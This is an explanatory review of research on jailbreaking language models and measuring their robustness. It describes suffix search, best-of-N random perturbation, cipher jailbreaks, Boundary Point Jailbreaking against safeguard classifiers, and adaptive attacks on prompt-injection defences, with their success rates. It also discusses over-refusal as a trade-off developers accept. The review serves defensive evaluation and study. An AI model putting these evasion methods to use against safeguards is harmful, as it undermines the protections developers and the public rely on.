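# What the record of jailbreak attacks shows about how robust AI models can be made

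## What a jailbreak is and what robustness can mean

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to give help its developer built it to refuse. Developers want these models to answer nearly everything but turn down a small class of requests, such as help with building a biological weapon or writing ransomware. Users easily got around the earliest chatbots' refusals. Developers have since blocked many of those methods, and attackers have found others. Some people see jailbreaks as engineering faults that become rarer and harder to find as defences improve. Others see them as evidence that nobody can make such a model refuse reliably. Much of the disagreement depends on what people mean by "broken", "robust" and "impossible".

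### How a deployed model comes to refuse

A language model trained only to predict text has no consistent tendency to refuse requests, so developers add refusal training. They show the model harmful requests, reward replies that decline, and adjust its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until declining becomes the likely response. This gives the model a tendency to refuse rather than a fixed rule. Because most chatbots pick each word partly at random, the same request can be refused on one try and answered on the next. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, describe what they observed as "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion".

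A model also doesn't have to choose between refusing a request outright and complying in full. With GPT-5, OpenAI began training for what it calls safe completions, which are judged by whether the reply is safe rather than whether the user's purpose looks bad. For example, a general answer to a biology question may be harmless even if a detailed answer would cause harm.

Safeguard classifiers are separate models that read the trained model's inputs or outputs and block those they classify as harmful. Anthropic starts from rules in ordinary language, such as that its model Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. It generates artificial examples from the rules and trains the classifiers on them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a later version that reads each reply together with the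 surrounding conversation, because attackers had exploited classifiers that read only the reply. A classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more.

According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI has added classifiers that track the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing a reply. When the activations suggest harmful content, the system pauses sending the reply to the user, runs a separate check, and then either resumes sending it or stops for good.

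Account-level monitoring looks across a user's interactions for patterns that may not be visible in any single message. When an account crosses a set risk threshold, OpenAI can send it to closer automated review, and in some cases to human reviewers, and can then restrict or ban it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company also made GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts the company rates as higher risk.

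New jailbreaks can defeat safeguards that held up when a model was released. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore advises developers in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* to keep reassessing their safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) illustrates how a developer might argue that its safeguards are sufficient. It includes a patching routine in which the developer adds jailbreaks to the training data after finding them in the classifiers' logs, on the internet or through a bounty programme.

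A test may target the model alone or the model together with the safeguards around it, and the results can differ greatly. OpenAI, for example, ran its own jailbreak evaluation of GPT-5.6 without the full set of production safeguards. Readers can't tell from a headline that a model "was jailbroken" which layers of defense the attacker had to get past.

Every layer can also block legitimate requests, which is called over-refusal, and developers accept some of it on purpose. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" in the classifiers for its Claude Fable 5 model, which block many harmless security requests that are close to dangerous ones. The company made this margin larger than for its earlier models. Reducing over-refusal can come with fewer safe replies to dangerous requests. On OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided needless refusal on 98.9% of benign requests, against 69.6% for the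 older GPT-5.4, but its share of safe replies to the most severe requests was slightly lower, at 94.3% against 96.1%. Better training can ease this trade-off, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports gains on both measures for GPT-6 Astra. Still, a robustness figure means little without the over-refusal rate, because a model could resist every jailbreak by refusing every request, which would make it useless.

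### What attackers have to work with

Some jailbreaks get an answer to one question and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak is a reusable method that works on most forbidden requests in a domain, though each study sets its own threshold for "most". Perez and Sharma count an attack only if it gets answers to all eight of their target questions, each about as detailed as an undefended model would give. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, applies the term to added text that works across many requests, possibly in unrelated domains. An attack that got full answers to six of the eight questions would fail Perez and Sharma's test but could easily count as universal elsewhere. Anthropic's draft scale of jailbreak severity scores breadth by degree rather than classifying each jailbreak as universal or not.

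Any claim about robustness also needs a threat model, which states the assumptions about what an attacker knows, what they can see and what resources they have. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) also calls for a definition of a successful attack and the population of requests the test samples from. Without these, two success rates may not measure the same thing.

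What the attacker can see matters most. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internals and can calculate how each small change to an input shifts the odds of a harmful answer. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's replies and has to infer how it works from them. Some attackers have access between these two levels. When outside testers examined GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed them its safety monitor's reasoning and live classifier labels, which ordinary users can't see. OpenAI calls AISI's version of this "grey box" access. A successful attack with this access overstates what an attacker without it could do in the same number of hours, but it does show what a patient attacker might work out.

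An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs knowing what defence it faces. It is a harder and more informative test than attacks that have already been published, since a defence that stops last year's published attacks may stop nothing else. Developers commission adaptive attacks through red-teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses.

### How one model can score 2% or 60%

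The usual measure of robustness is the attack success rate, which is the share of forbidden requests on which an attack succeeds within a stated number of attempts, according to a stated judge. The judge is the person or program that decides whether a reply counts as harmful help.

Take a list of 50 forbidden requests, and suppose that on any single attempt each has a 2% chance of drawing a harmful answer. One attempt per request gives, on average, one success in 50, a rate of 2%. Now allow K attempts and count a request as a success if any attempt works. For independent attempts with success probability p, the chance of at least one success is

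1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 45 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^45, or about 60%, with no change to the model. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that scored one method on a single reply per request and its rival on the best of 392.

Changing the judge can have the same effect. With one attempt per request, if 29 of the 49 failures are replies that neither refuse nor help, such as a garbled paragraph, a judge that only searches for refusal phrases will count all 29 as successes and report 30 out of 50, or 60%. The gap was wider in a real test by Nguyen and colleagues, who scored one attack at 96.0% with a keyword judge and at 2.7% with a language model that graded the content of the replies. Many of the replies that the keyword judge counted as successes had only translated the request back into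 English. Even a careful judge has a pass mark that somebody chose. The judge in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) checks whether a reply covers a minimum number of topics from a list, and a higher minimum means a lower success rate.

The list of requests can also inflate the measured success rate. If 30 of the 50 "forbidden" requests are actually harmless, the model will answer them, as it should, and the rate will again be about 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues found such requests in a published test set, including one for tips on using adult dating apps.

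Two refinements matter for reading real results. The formula assumes that every request is equally hard. If the 2% comes instead from one request that the model always answers and 49 that it never does, 45 attempts still give 2%, so a single-attempt figure cannot predict what persistence will achieve. The other refinement concerns a judge's mistakes. Write α for the true success rate, T for the share of real successes that the judge recognises and F for the share of failures that it wrongly passes. The expected measured rate is then

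T × α + F × (1 − α)

Suppose 2% of attacks succeed (α), and the judge flags 90% of the successful attacks (T) and wrongly flags 10% of the failed ones (F). The measured success rate is then 11.6%, and 9.8 of those percentage points are false alarms. As a defence improves, false alarms make up a larger share of its reported failure rate.

### Absolute, statistical and cost robustness

Absolute robustness means no input within the threat model succeeds. Statistical robustness means attacks succeed at no more than a stated rate. Resource robustness means finding a working attack requires more than a stated amount of time, skill or money.

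One system can fail the absolute standard and meet the other two. Suppose a company requires that at most one in 1,000 attempts from a specified mix of attacks succeeds, and that an expert without inside access needs at least 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak. Testers measure a success rate of one in 2,000, and such an expert finds a universal jailbreak after 300 hours. The system meets both targets but is not absolutely robust, because a single working input rules that out.

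OpenAI grants that some universal jailbreaks will probably exist for any model, and it aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort to discover them. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that experts found universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two models released six months apart, but needed about 40 times as much effort for one model as for the other.

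Each of the weaker standards has a limitation. If 3,000 random attempts from the specified mix all fail, the true success rate for that mix is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. But attackers do not choose at random, and an adaptive attacker will look for attacks the sample missed. Even a low success rate also leaves a model vulnerable to repeated attempts. At 0.1% per attempt, 1,000 independent attempts on a request have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If account-level monitoring suspends the user after 20 attempts, that chance falls to 2%. Monitoring can therefore add robustness without changing the model's replies, although an attacker can make more attempts by opening more accounts.

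Measuring robustness by the effort needed to find a jailbreak is a problem because later attackers may be able to copy it. Anthropic rates a jailbreak as more severe the more easily others can obtain it, and gives techniques that are already public the full score on that measure. A defence that took 300 hours to beat may take the next attacker five minutes, unless the developer patches the weakness first.

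### In principle and in practice

The dispute over robustness depends on a distinction CNAS draws between vulnerability in principle and vulnerability in practice. It argues that every model is vulnerable in principle, because a model approximates the line between permitted and forbidden requests from training data, and no approximation generalises perfectly. In practice, it says, developers can strengthen their defences enough to keep successful attacks to a minimum. Both claims can be true, because an input that defeats the model can exist and still be hard to find.

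People who argue from the record of jailbreaks tend to slide between four claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers have broken every system tested so far | A working attack on each tested system | One tested system that competent attackers failed to break |
| Attackers can break every system of present design | Continued success on new systems, plus an explanation of why the weakness recurs | A proof, for one such system, that no input within the threat model succeeds |
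| Attackers can break every possible useful system | A theorem whose assumptions hold for all useful systems | One useful system of any design with a proof of absolute robustness |
| Breaking a system is always cheap | Low costs even against the best-defended systems | One system that skilled attackers could break only at great expense, or not at all |

The claim about systems tested so far is historical, and AISI provides strong evidence for it, having found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Whether a system has been broken still depends on what counts as broken. Perez and Sharma report that more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming produced no universal jailbreak by their eight-question standard, but CNAS notes that attackers did find narrower ones.

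Generalizing from that history to all systems of current design is an inference, and it is only as strong as the explanation behind it. If the weakness comes from learning a boundary from examples, as CNAS holds, then future systems that learn refusals the same way should share it. A long run of failed attacks on one system would make the claim about all systems less plausible but would not refute it, because the attackers may have missed something.

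No number of broken systems can prove that every possible useful system can be broken, because people can test only the systems they have built. Proving that claim requires mathematics, and the claim must be limited to useful systems because a model that refuses everything cannot be jailbroken. If the proof had a gap, the claim would be unproven but could still be true.

The claim that jailbreaking always takes little effort is the easiest to refute, because one counterexample is enough. But a relative increase in effort doesn't refute it, since forty times ten minutes is still less than a working day. A counterexample must show that the total effort for a capable attacker, under a stated threat model, is large compared with what the attacker stands to gain.

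A proof that a working jailbreak exists would not show how hard it is to find. Some guess will open any password-protected account, but the account is still safe because guessing takes too long and the site locks the user out after a few tries. How far this comparison holds for language models depends on the feedback attackers get. Someone who enters a wrong password doesn't learn how close it was, whereas CNAS describes attackers who build a score from a model's responses alone and use it to improve the next attempt.

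## Laboratory attacks on refusal training and published defences

Researchers had a decade of practice breaking defences for image classifiers, programs that label what a picture shows, before they turned to chatbots. By 2013 several groups had found that they could fool these programs with adversarial examples, which are pictures changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the classifier give the wrong label. Many groups proposed defences, and other groups broke most of them. Some of the researchers who broke these defences, including Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, later tested defences for language models in much the same way.

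### The precedent of image classifiers

An attacker with white-box access makes an adversarial example by following the gradient, a calculation of how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The attacker changes the picture slightly in the direction that most increases the error, recalculates the gradient, and repeats, keeping the total change under a set limit. A defence can stop this search by putting each picture through a processing step that has no usable gradient, but the pictures that fool the classifier still exist.

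Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as robust to white-box attacks, without a mathematical proof, and seven relied on obfuscated gradients. When a processing step blocked the gradient, the researchers used a smooth approximation of that step to work out the direction of attack. They averaged over many random changes if a defence altered the picture at random. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially. Under attack, the six classifiers labelled at most 9% of pictures correctly.

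The remaining two defences used adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks during training and teach the model to label the attacked pictures correctly. A model trained with one of these defences still labelled 47% of pictures correctly under attack, consistent with its designers' claims. A standard classifier scores about 95% on the same kind of pictures when not under attack, so the protection was real but partial.

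Poor testing explains some of these failures. Almost nobody tested defences against adaptive attacks in 2017, but by 2020 nearly everybody did. To find out whether the newer defences were any better, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose 13 from three leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and reported every result. They got around all 13, and most added no robustness. The attacks needed no new technical tools, but no single attack worked on every defence. Many designers had tested their defence with someone else's attack on a different defence, without adapting it.

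Tramèr and colleagues were careful not to call the underlying techniques worthless. A few approaches have survived adaptive testing, though *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists serious limits. Adversarial training scales poorly to large models and doesn't carry over to kinds of attack the developers didn't train on. Certified defences come with a proof, but it typically covers only the smallest of the changes a person would fail to notice.

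### Adversarial suffixes and their transfer

Text is harder to attack this way because a word, unlike a pixel, can't be changed slightly. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) instead searched over tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. Their attack adds a string of tokens, called an adversarial suffix, to the end of a forbidden request. The attacker uses the gradient to find replacement tokens that might make the model more likely to start its reply by agreeing, tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. They wanted a universal jailbreak, a single suffix that would work after any request.

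The search needs white-box access, so researchers run it on open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Zou and colleagues reported that it reliably broke the models they optimised against, and that the suffixes also worked to some extent on models they could only query. They counted a reply as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of stock refusals, which Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) reproduce in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. Nguyen and colleagues showed that keyword matching like this can greatly overstate success, though it may do so less for suffixes. *AnchorRep* (2026), which proposes a defence against suffix attacks, reports that a trained classifier gave success rates similar to those from keyword matching.

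The success of suffix attacks also depends heavily on the model. In AnchorRep's tests, suffixes optimised directly on each target succeeded on 77% of 100 forbidden requests with a Mistral model and 5% with Meta's Llama-3-8B. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, had found a similar split among 13 open models and linked it to training. Models trained on comparisons between better and worse replies were extremely hard to jailbreak with suffixes, even with direct optimisation. Models trained only to imitate example replies were easy to jailbreak, although they also refused a range of unsafe requests when asked plainly.

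Someone attacking a closed model such as GPT-5 can't compute its gradients and has to hope that a suffix from an open model will transfer. Meade and colleagues found transfer inconsistent even between open models. In *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025), transferred suffixes succeeded on 17% of attempts against GPT-4 and 15.5% against GPT-3.5. Newer closed models have done better in a related setting, prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads while working for somebody else. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) took suffixes optimised on a small Qwen model and tried them elsewhere:

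- They succeeded 24% to 30% of the time on a much larger Qwen model.
- They succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.
- Their best result on a model from another family was 7.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Even light retraining can defeat a suffix. *Snare* (2026), another defence paper, found that suffixes hardly transferred between a model and a lightly adapted version of it. By contrast, *SlotGCG* (2026), which also optimises where the extra tokens go, reports strong transfer from an old open model to closed ones, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On balance, the evidence does not support the idea that one suffix can jailbreak every model. Suffixes transfer between some pairs of models and hardly at all between others, and an outsider can't easily predict which.

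### Simple attacks fitted to each model

A model that resists adversarial suffixes may still be vulnerable to other attacks. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) tailored their attacks to what they could learn about each model. For some models, this included the probabilities assigned to possible next words, which some developers expose to paying customers. The attacks succeeded on all 50 forbidden requests with every model they tested, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 and 3.5, three sizes of Llama-2 and a model trained specifically to resist adversarial attacks. Llama-2 and Claude had held up well against earlier attacks.

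*AnchorRep* attributes the suffix search's 5% success rate against Llama-3-8B to Meta's "robust refusal behavior", but Andriushchenko and colleagues also got 100% on this model. Both teams drew their requests from the same collection, so the choice of requests can hardly explain a gap of 95 points. More likely, the suffix search is a poor tool for attacking this model. Meade and colleagues' finding about models trained on comparisons needs the same caution, because it shows only that those models resist one kind of search.

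The result is also limited by its small sample of fifty requests, and outsiders don't always get to see word probabilities. It covers safety-trained models as they were in 2024 and doesn't show how well today's combinations of classifiers and account-level monitoring would do.

### Twelve defences against stronger attacks

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences for language models. The papers that introduced these defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. The team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

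Only two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. The other ten target prompt injection. The two problems share many techniques, but the user is the attacker in a jailbreak and the victim in an injection. People often cite the paper as proof that jailbreak defences don't work, but its evidence on jailbreaks specifically comes from those two defences.

The defences fall into four groups:

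- Prompting defences add text around the input. Spotlighting marks the trusted parts, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a protective instruction that its designers optimised against known attacks.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate detectors that flag suspicious text.
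- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the suspicious text. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if it takes the same actions, since planted instructions are then the likely cause.

Each attack repeatedly proposes candidate inputs, scores how well they work, and uses the best to produce the next batch. The team used the gradient-based suffix search of Zou and colleagues only against RPO, because they consider gradient attacks on text unreliable. That search also needs 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to produce one short suffix. In their other automated attacks, language models wrote the candidates. In the reinforcement-learning version, the attacking model sees the target's reply and a score, tries again, and learns over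 many sessions what works. In the search version, one model rewrites promising attempts while another rates them, with a limit of 800 queries.

The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 98% of requests against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, the two jailbreak defences. The requests came from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The suffix search reached 96% against RPO. Among the prompt-injection defences, MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a 2% attack success rate, which the team raised to 96%. The team also beat StruQ and Data Sentinel in every case they tried. They checked all the successful attacks by hand, because an automated attacker can learn to fool the scoring program instead of the target.

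The team tested the rest in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an AI agent handles email, travel and chat. The table compares AgentDojo's own fixed attack with the adaptive search, and gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed with each defence switched on.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Fixed attack (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Adaptive search (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Adaptive search (GPT-5 Mini) |
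|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so using it to test a new defence on that model would have shown perfect robustness whatever the defence did. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time on the same undefended model.

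Some defences helped more than others. PIGuard cut the search's success rate on Gemini from 100% to 71%, but the agent then completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks instead of 74%. Spotlighting made almost no difference on Gemini, but on GPT-5 Mini it lowered the success rate from 75% to 47%. That drop may be a real benefit or luck, because the team ran the search once per scenario and says that results vary a lot between runs. The team believes a bigger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini at a high rate, which is plausible given the rest of the paper but is still a prediction.

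#### The human attackers

The team also held a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections for AgentDojo and could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. Nobody told them which model they were attacking or that a defence might be in place. In the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the automated search attempted, at least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

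The 100% means that every scenario was broken by at least one person, and up to several hundred people tried each one. Most individual submissions failed. Against MELON, between 0.0% and 2.4% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model. If each submission had an independent 0.4% chance of success, 500 submissions would produce at least one success 87% of the time. Individuals did less well than the group. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best broke 75% and the other two did worse than the automated search.

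The submission rates are also a poor measure of how much each defence helped. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with the PromptGuard detector in place, compared with 9.3% without it. Differences in who took part and how hard they tried seem a likelier explanation than the detector making the agent easier to attack, and such differences could just as easily hide a defence's benefit.

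### A detector that resisted its designers' attacks

Newer work mostly repeats the pattern, with one claimed exception. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested four detectors that look for signs of a jailbreak in a model's activations. Their attacker had full white-box access and modified the suffix search to aim at two things at once, getting a harmful answer and looking harmless to the detector. They measured how often it managed both:

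success rate × (1 − share of attacks detected)

Averaged over the four detectors, the attacker succeeded 60% of the time on Llama-2-7B and 88% on Vicuna-7B. Three of the detectors checked the activations at only one or a chosen few of the model's many layers, so the attacker could hide the harmful signal in the others.

Their own detector, MTK, limited the same kind of attacker to 17% and 13%. It compares each prompt with a bank of harmless and harmful examples at every layer, and flags prompts whose closeness to the harmless examples changes in an unusual way from layer to layer. MTK flagged 2% of harmless questions that sound alarming, such as one about Harry Potter's criminal history, while one rival flagged 55%.

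This is a better result than most defence papers report, because the designers built an attack specifically against their system. But MTK uses only the ranking of a prompt's neighbours, and a ranking has no usable gradient, so their attack had to rely on an approximation. Athalye and colleagues found that several image defences had looked strong because they lacked usable gradients. The attacks Nasr and colleagues used don't need gradients and would probably be a harder test. The adaptive experiment by Zhang and colleagues also used just two models, both small and old by 2026 standards. For now, MTK is a promising defence that has survived its designers' attacks, but so had many defences that were later broken.

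### Whether the answers are useful

So far, an attack has counted as a success if the model did something it should have refused. An injection that deletes a file does harm whenever it succeeds in this sense. A jailbreak that extracts technical instructions does harm only if the instructions are good, and some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier evidence. StrongREJECT, a 2024 test that grades how specific and convincing answers are, showed that many published attacks produced answers that nominally complied but were worse than the answers to normal requests. A 2025 study by Nikolić and colleagues named this loss of quality the "jailbreak tax". It ranged from almost nothing to more than 90%, and was heaviest for attacks in which another language model rewrites the request.

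A large tax would be good news for defenders, since it would mean that many successful jailbreaks were less dangerous than their success rates imply. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, checked whether it applied to more capable models. They ran 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five multiple-choice benchmarks in biology and other sciences. The questions were harmless, so the researchers could measure each model's accuracy with and without the jailbreak. They expressed the loss as a share of the original score:

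(normal accuracy − accuracy under jailbreak) ÷ normal accuracy

By this measure, a model that drops from 60% to 40% has lost a third of its capability. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

The jailbreaks reduced the performance of Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model tested, by 33.1% on average. Claude Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning, lost 7.7%. Much of the difference came from the codes and ciphers that 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used to disguise the request. Haiku often failed to decode the question, while larger models could decode it and still had capacity left to answer. Adversarial suffixes barely reduced any model's performance.

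The strongest attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, was also one of the least damaging to the model's answers. This automated black-box method searches for text to put in front of a request so that safeguard classifiers let the request through. On 25 harmful biology requests, it got 92% to 100% of exchanges past the Constitutional Classifiers that Anthropic had deployed, and it reduced Opus 4.6's benchmark scores by only 2%. Some complex ciphers also got past the classifiers on at least half the requests, but they reduced the model's capability by about a third. Most of the other jailbreaks hardly ever got through.

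The 7.7% average mostly describes attacks that current classifiers would stop. Boundary Point Jailbreaking is more relevant, and it caused almost no loss of capability. Jailbreaks still reduce capability on some kinds of work, however. Across all models, the benchmark that needed the most reasoning showed a 21.8% loss, against 12.0% for the one that needed the least. In a preliminary test of a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on average under a subset of the jailbreaks. Someone trying to build a weapon would need help with long, difficult tasks more than with quiz questions. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to rely on lost capability when they argue that a model is safe, which seems right given how little the best attack reduced it.

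### From one broken defence to the next

Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. A successful adaptive attack therefore refutes a claim of robustness, but only for a particular defence under a particular threat model. Nasr and colleagues have convincingly refuted such claims for Circuit Breakers and RPO.

Whether these results show that all defences fail depends on how the researchers chose which ones to test. Tramèr and colleagues and Nasr and colleagues both chose defences that cover a variety of ideas, which makes their results more informative than if they had picked only easy targets. But Nasr and colleagues also left out a whole class of injection defences because their attack was bound to fail against them in most of the scenarios. In these systems, which include one called CaMeL, the agent decides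 on its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so planted instructions can't change the plan. Such an agent can handle only a limited set of tasks. This approach also wouldn't stop a jailbreak, because the harmful instruction in a jailbreak comes from the user, whose request the agent is supposed to plan around. Still, leaving these systems out partly explains why every defence the team tested failed.

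Laboratory attackers also have large advantages over an outsider with an ordinary account. Nasr and colleagues gave their search attack the detectors' confidence scores, and their attacks on the two jailbreak defences used the probabilities that the model assigned to harmful text. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and said they were not trying to measure how hard each defence was to break. Their simulated attackers also never lost an account for making too many attempts.

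Some of that access was unnecessary. The search attack beat MELON 76% of the time on one model without knowing how the defence worked, and full knowledge raised that to 95%. The competition's participants had no inside information about the defences and still broke all 29 scenarios. But they could see the agent's reasoning and actions after every attempt, which someone who hides instructions in a stranger's email can't do. An ordinary user trying to jailbreak a chatbot sees each reply, but may have to get past classifiers whose scores are hidden, and the company can close the user's account.

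## How attack success grows with attempts and examples

An attacker who sees only a chatbot's replies can still repeat a request, which gives the model more chances to comply. The attacker can also send a long message with hundreds of made-up examples of the model complying, which makes it more likely to comply with the next request. Researchers have measured how success grows with attempts and with examples, and both curves look roughly like power laws. In the simplest power law, multiplying the number of attempts by ten always cuts the remaining failures by the same factor. Such a curve never levels off, so people often take it as evidence that a patient attacker will eventually get any request answered, but whether the data support that depends on the requests that no attack has yet gotten answered.

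### Repeating a request with random changes

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested one of the simplest possible black-box attacks in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. A program makes small random changes to the spelling and capitalisation of a forbidden request, sends it, and repeats with new changes until the model gives a harmful answer or N attempts have failed. The results of earlier attempts don't affect later changes. The researchers allowed up to 10,000 attempts on each of 159 HarmBench requests, and checked by hand every answer that their automated judge flagged.

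| System | Requests broken within 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% |
| Cygnet, a commercial defended model | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% |

A single plain request worked 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Much of the gain came within the first 100 attempts per request, by which point the attack had succeeded on 41% of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and on 50% on GPT-4o for $9. Hughes and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it gave relevant information, even incomplete, which is a much easier standard than Perez and Sharma's eight detailed answers. They also turned off Gemini's optional safety filter, since an attacker would do the same.

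The random changes work because they add variety. At 500 attempts, they succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as resending the unchanged text, depending on the model. No particular change seemed to matter. When the researchers resent prompts that had worked once, the prompts worked again only 15% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) concludes that a best-of-N figure is meaningful only if the N attempts really differ. Unless the attacker varies the input, or the model or its defence responds partly at random, 10,000 attempts will give the same result as one.

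These are all 2024 models, but at least one later model did no better. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of attack on GPT-4.1-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Within 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded on 93% of the HarmBench requests according to one automated judge and 89% according to another. GPT-4.1-mini is a small model, so this result is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

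There is less evidence on safeguard classifiers. Hughes and colleagues did not test them separately and suggested them as a subject for later work. The closest evidence is a test by Zhu and colleagues, in which Boundary Point Jailbreaking beat Anthropic's classifiers and most other jailbreaks did not. Boundary Point Jailbreaking uses the replies to guide its search, so the result suggests that blind repetition is less effective against a classifier than repeated attempts guided by earlier replies. However, the experiment did not measure a best-of-N curve.

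### Where the power law comes from

Hughes and colleagues found that their results fitted the formula

−log(ASR) ≈ aN^(−b)

where ASR is the share of requests broken within N attempts, a sets the overall level and b sets how quickly the attack improves. When ASR is close to 100%, −log(ASR) is almost the same as the share of requests still refused. So the formula says that the share still refused falls as N^(−b).

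The power law seems surprising because, by the earlier formula for repeated attempts, a request with success chance p per attempt fails all N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N. This probability falls exponentially, which is much faster than any power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalysed the best-of-N data and found that it did fall exponentially for individual requests, and that the power law appeared only in the average over all requests.

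Their explanation is that requests differ in difficulty. Write f(p) for the density of requests whose per-attempt success chance is p. The average share still refused is then

∫ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp, taken from p = 0 to p = 1

For large N, only requests with very small p are still standing, so what matters is the shape of f near zero. Suppose that f(p) is close to C × p^(b−1) there, for some constant C. For small p, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np), and the integral becomes approximately

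C ∫ p^(b−1) e^(−Np) dp

The upper limit can go to infinity with almost no effect, because e^(−Np) is tiny for larger values of p. Substituting u = Np takes a factor of N^(−b) outside the integral, and what remains is a constant, the gamma function Γ(b). So

share still refused ≈ C Γ(b) N^(−b)

Informally, N attempts will usually break any request with p well above 1/N. The requests that remain unbroken are mostly those with p below about 1/N, and with this density their share of the list shrinks as N^(−b). When b is small, the list has many very hard requests, so the attack's success rate rises slowly as N grows.

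Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average requires this kind of density near zero. Their account also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with attack success rising faster than any power law. By their count, the attack succeeded on every request to that model within its budget, so there was no group of extremely hard requests to slow the average. Hughes and colleagues reported a lower figure, 94%, probably because their hand checks rejected some answers that the automated judge had passed. Some requests seem to be inherently hard, since Hughes and colleagues found that requests succeeded in a similar order from model to model, with rank correlations mostly between 0.6 and 0.8.

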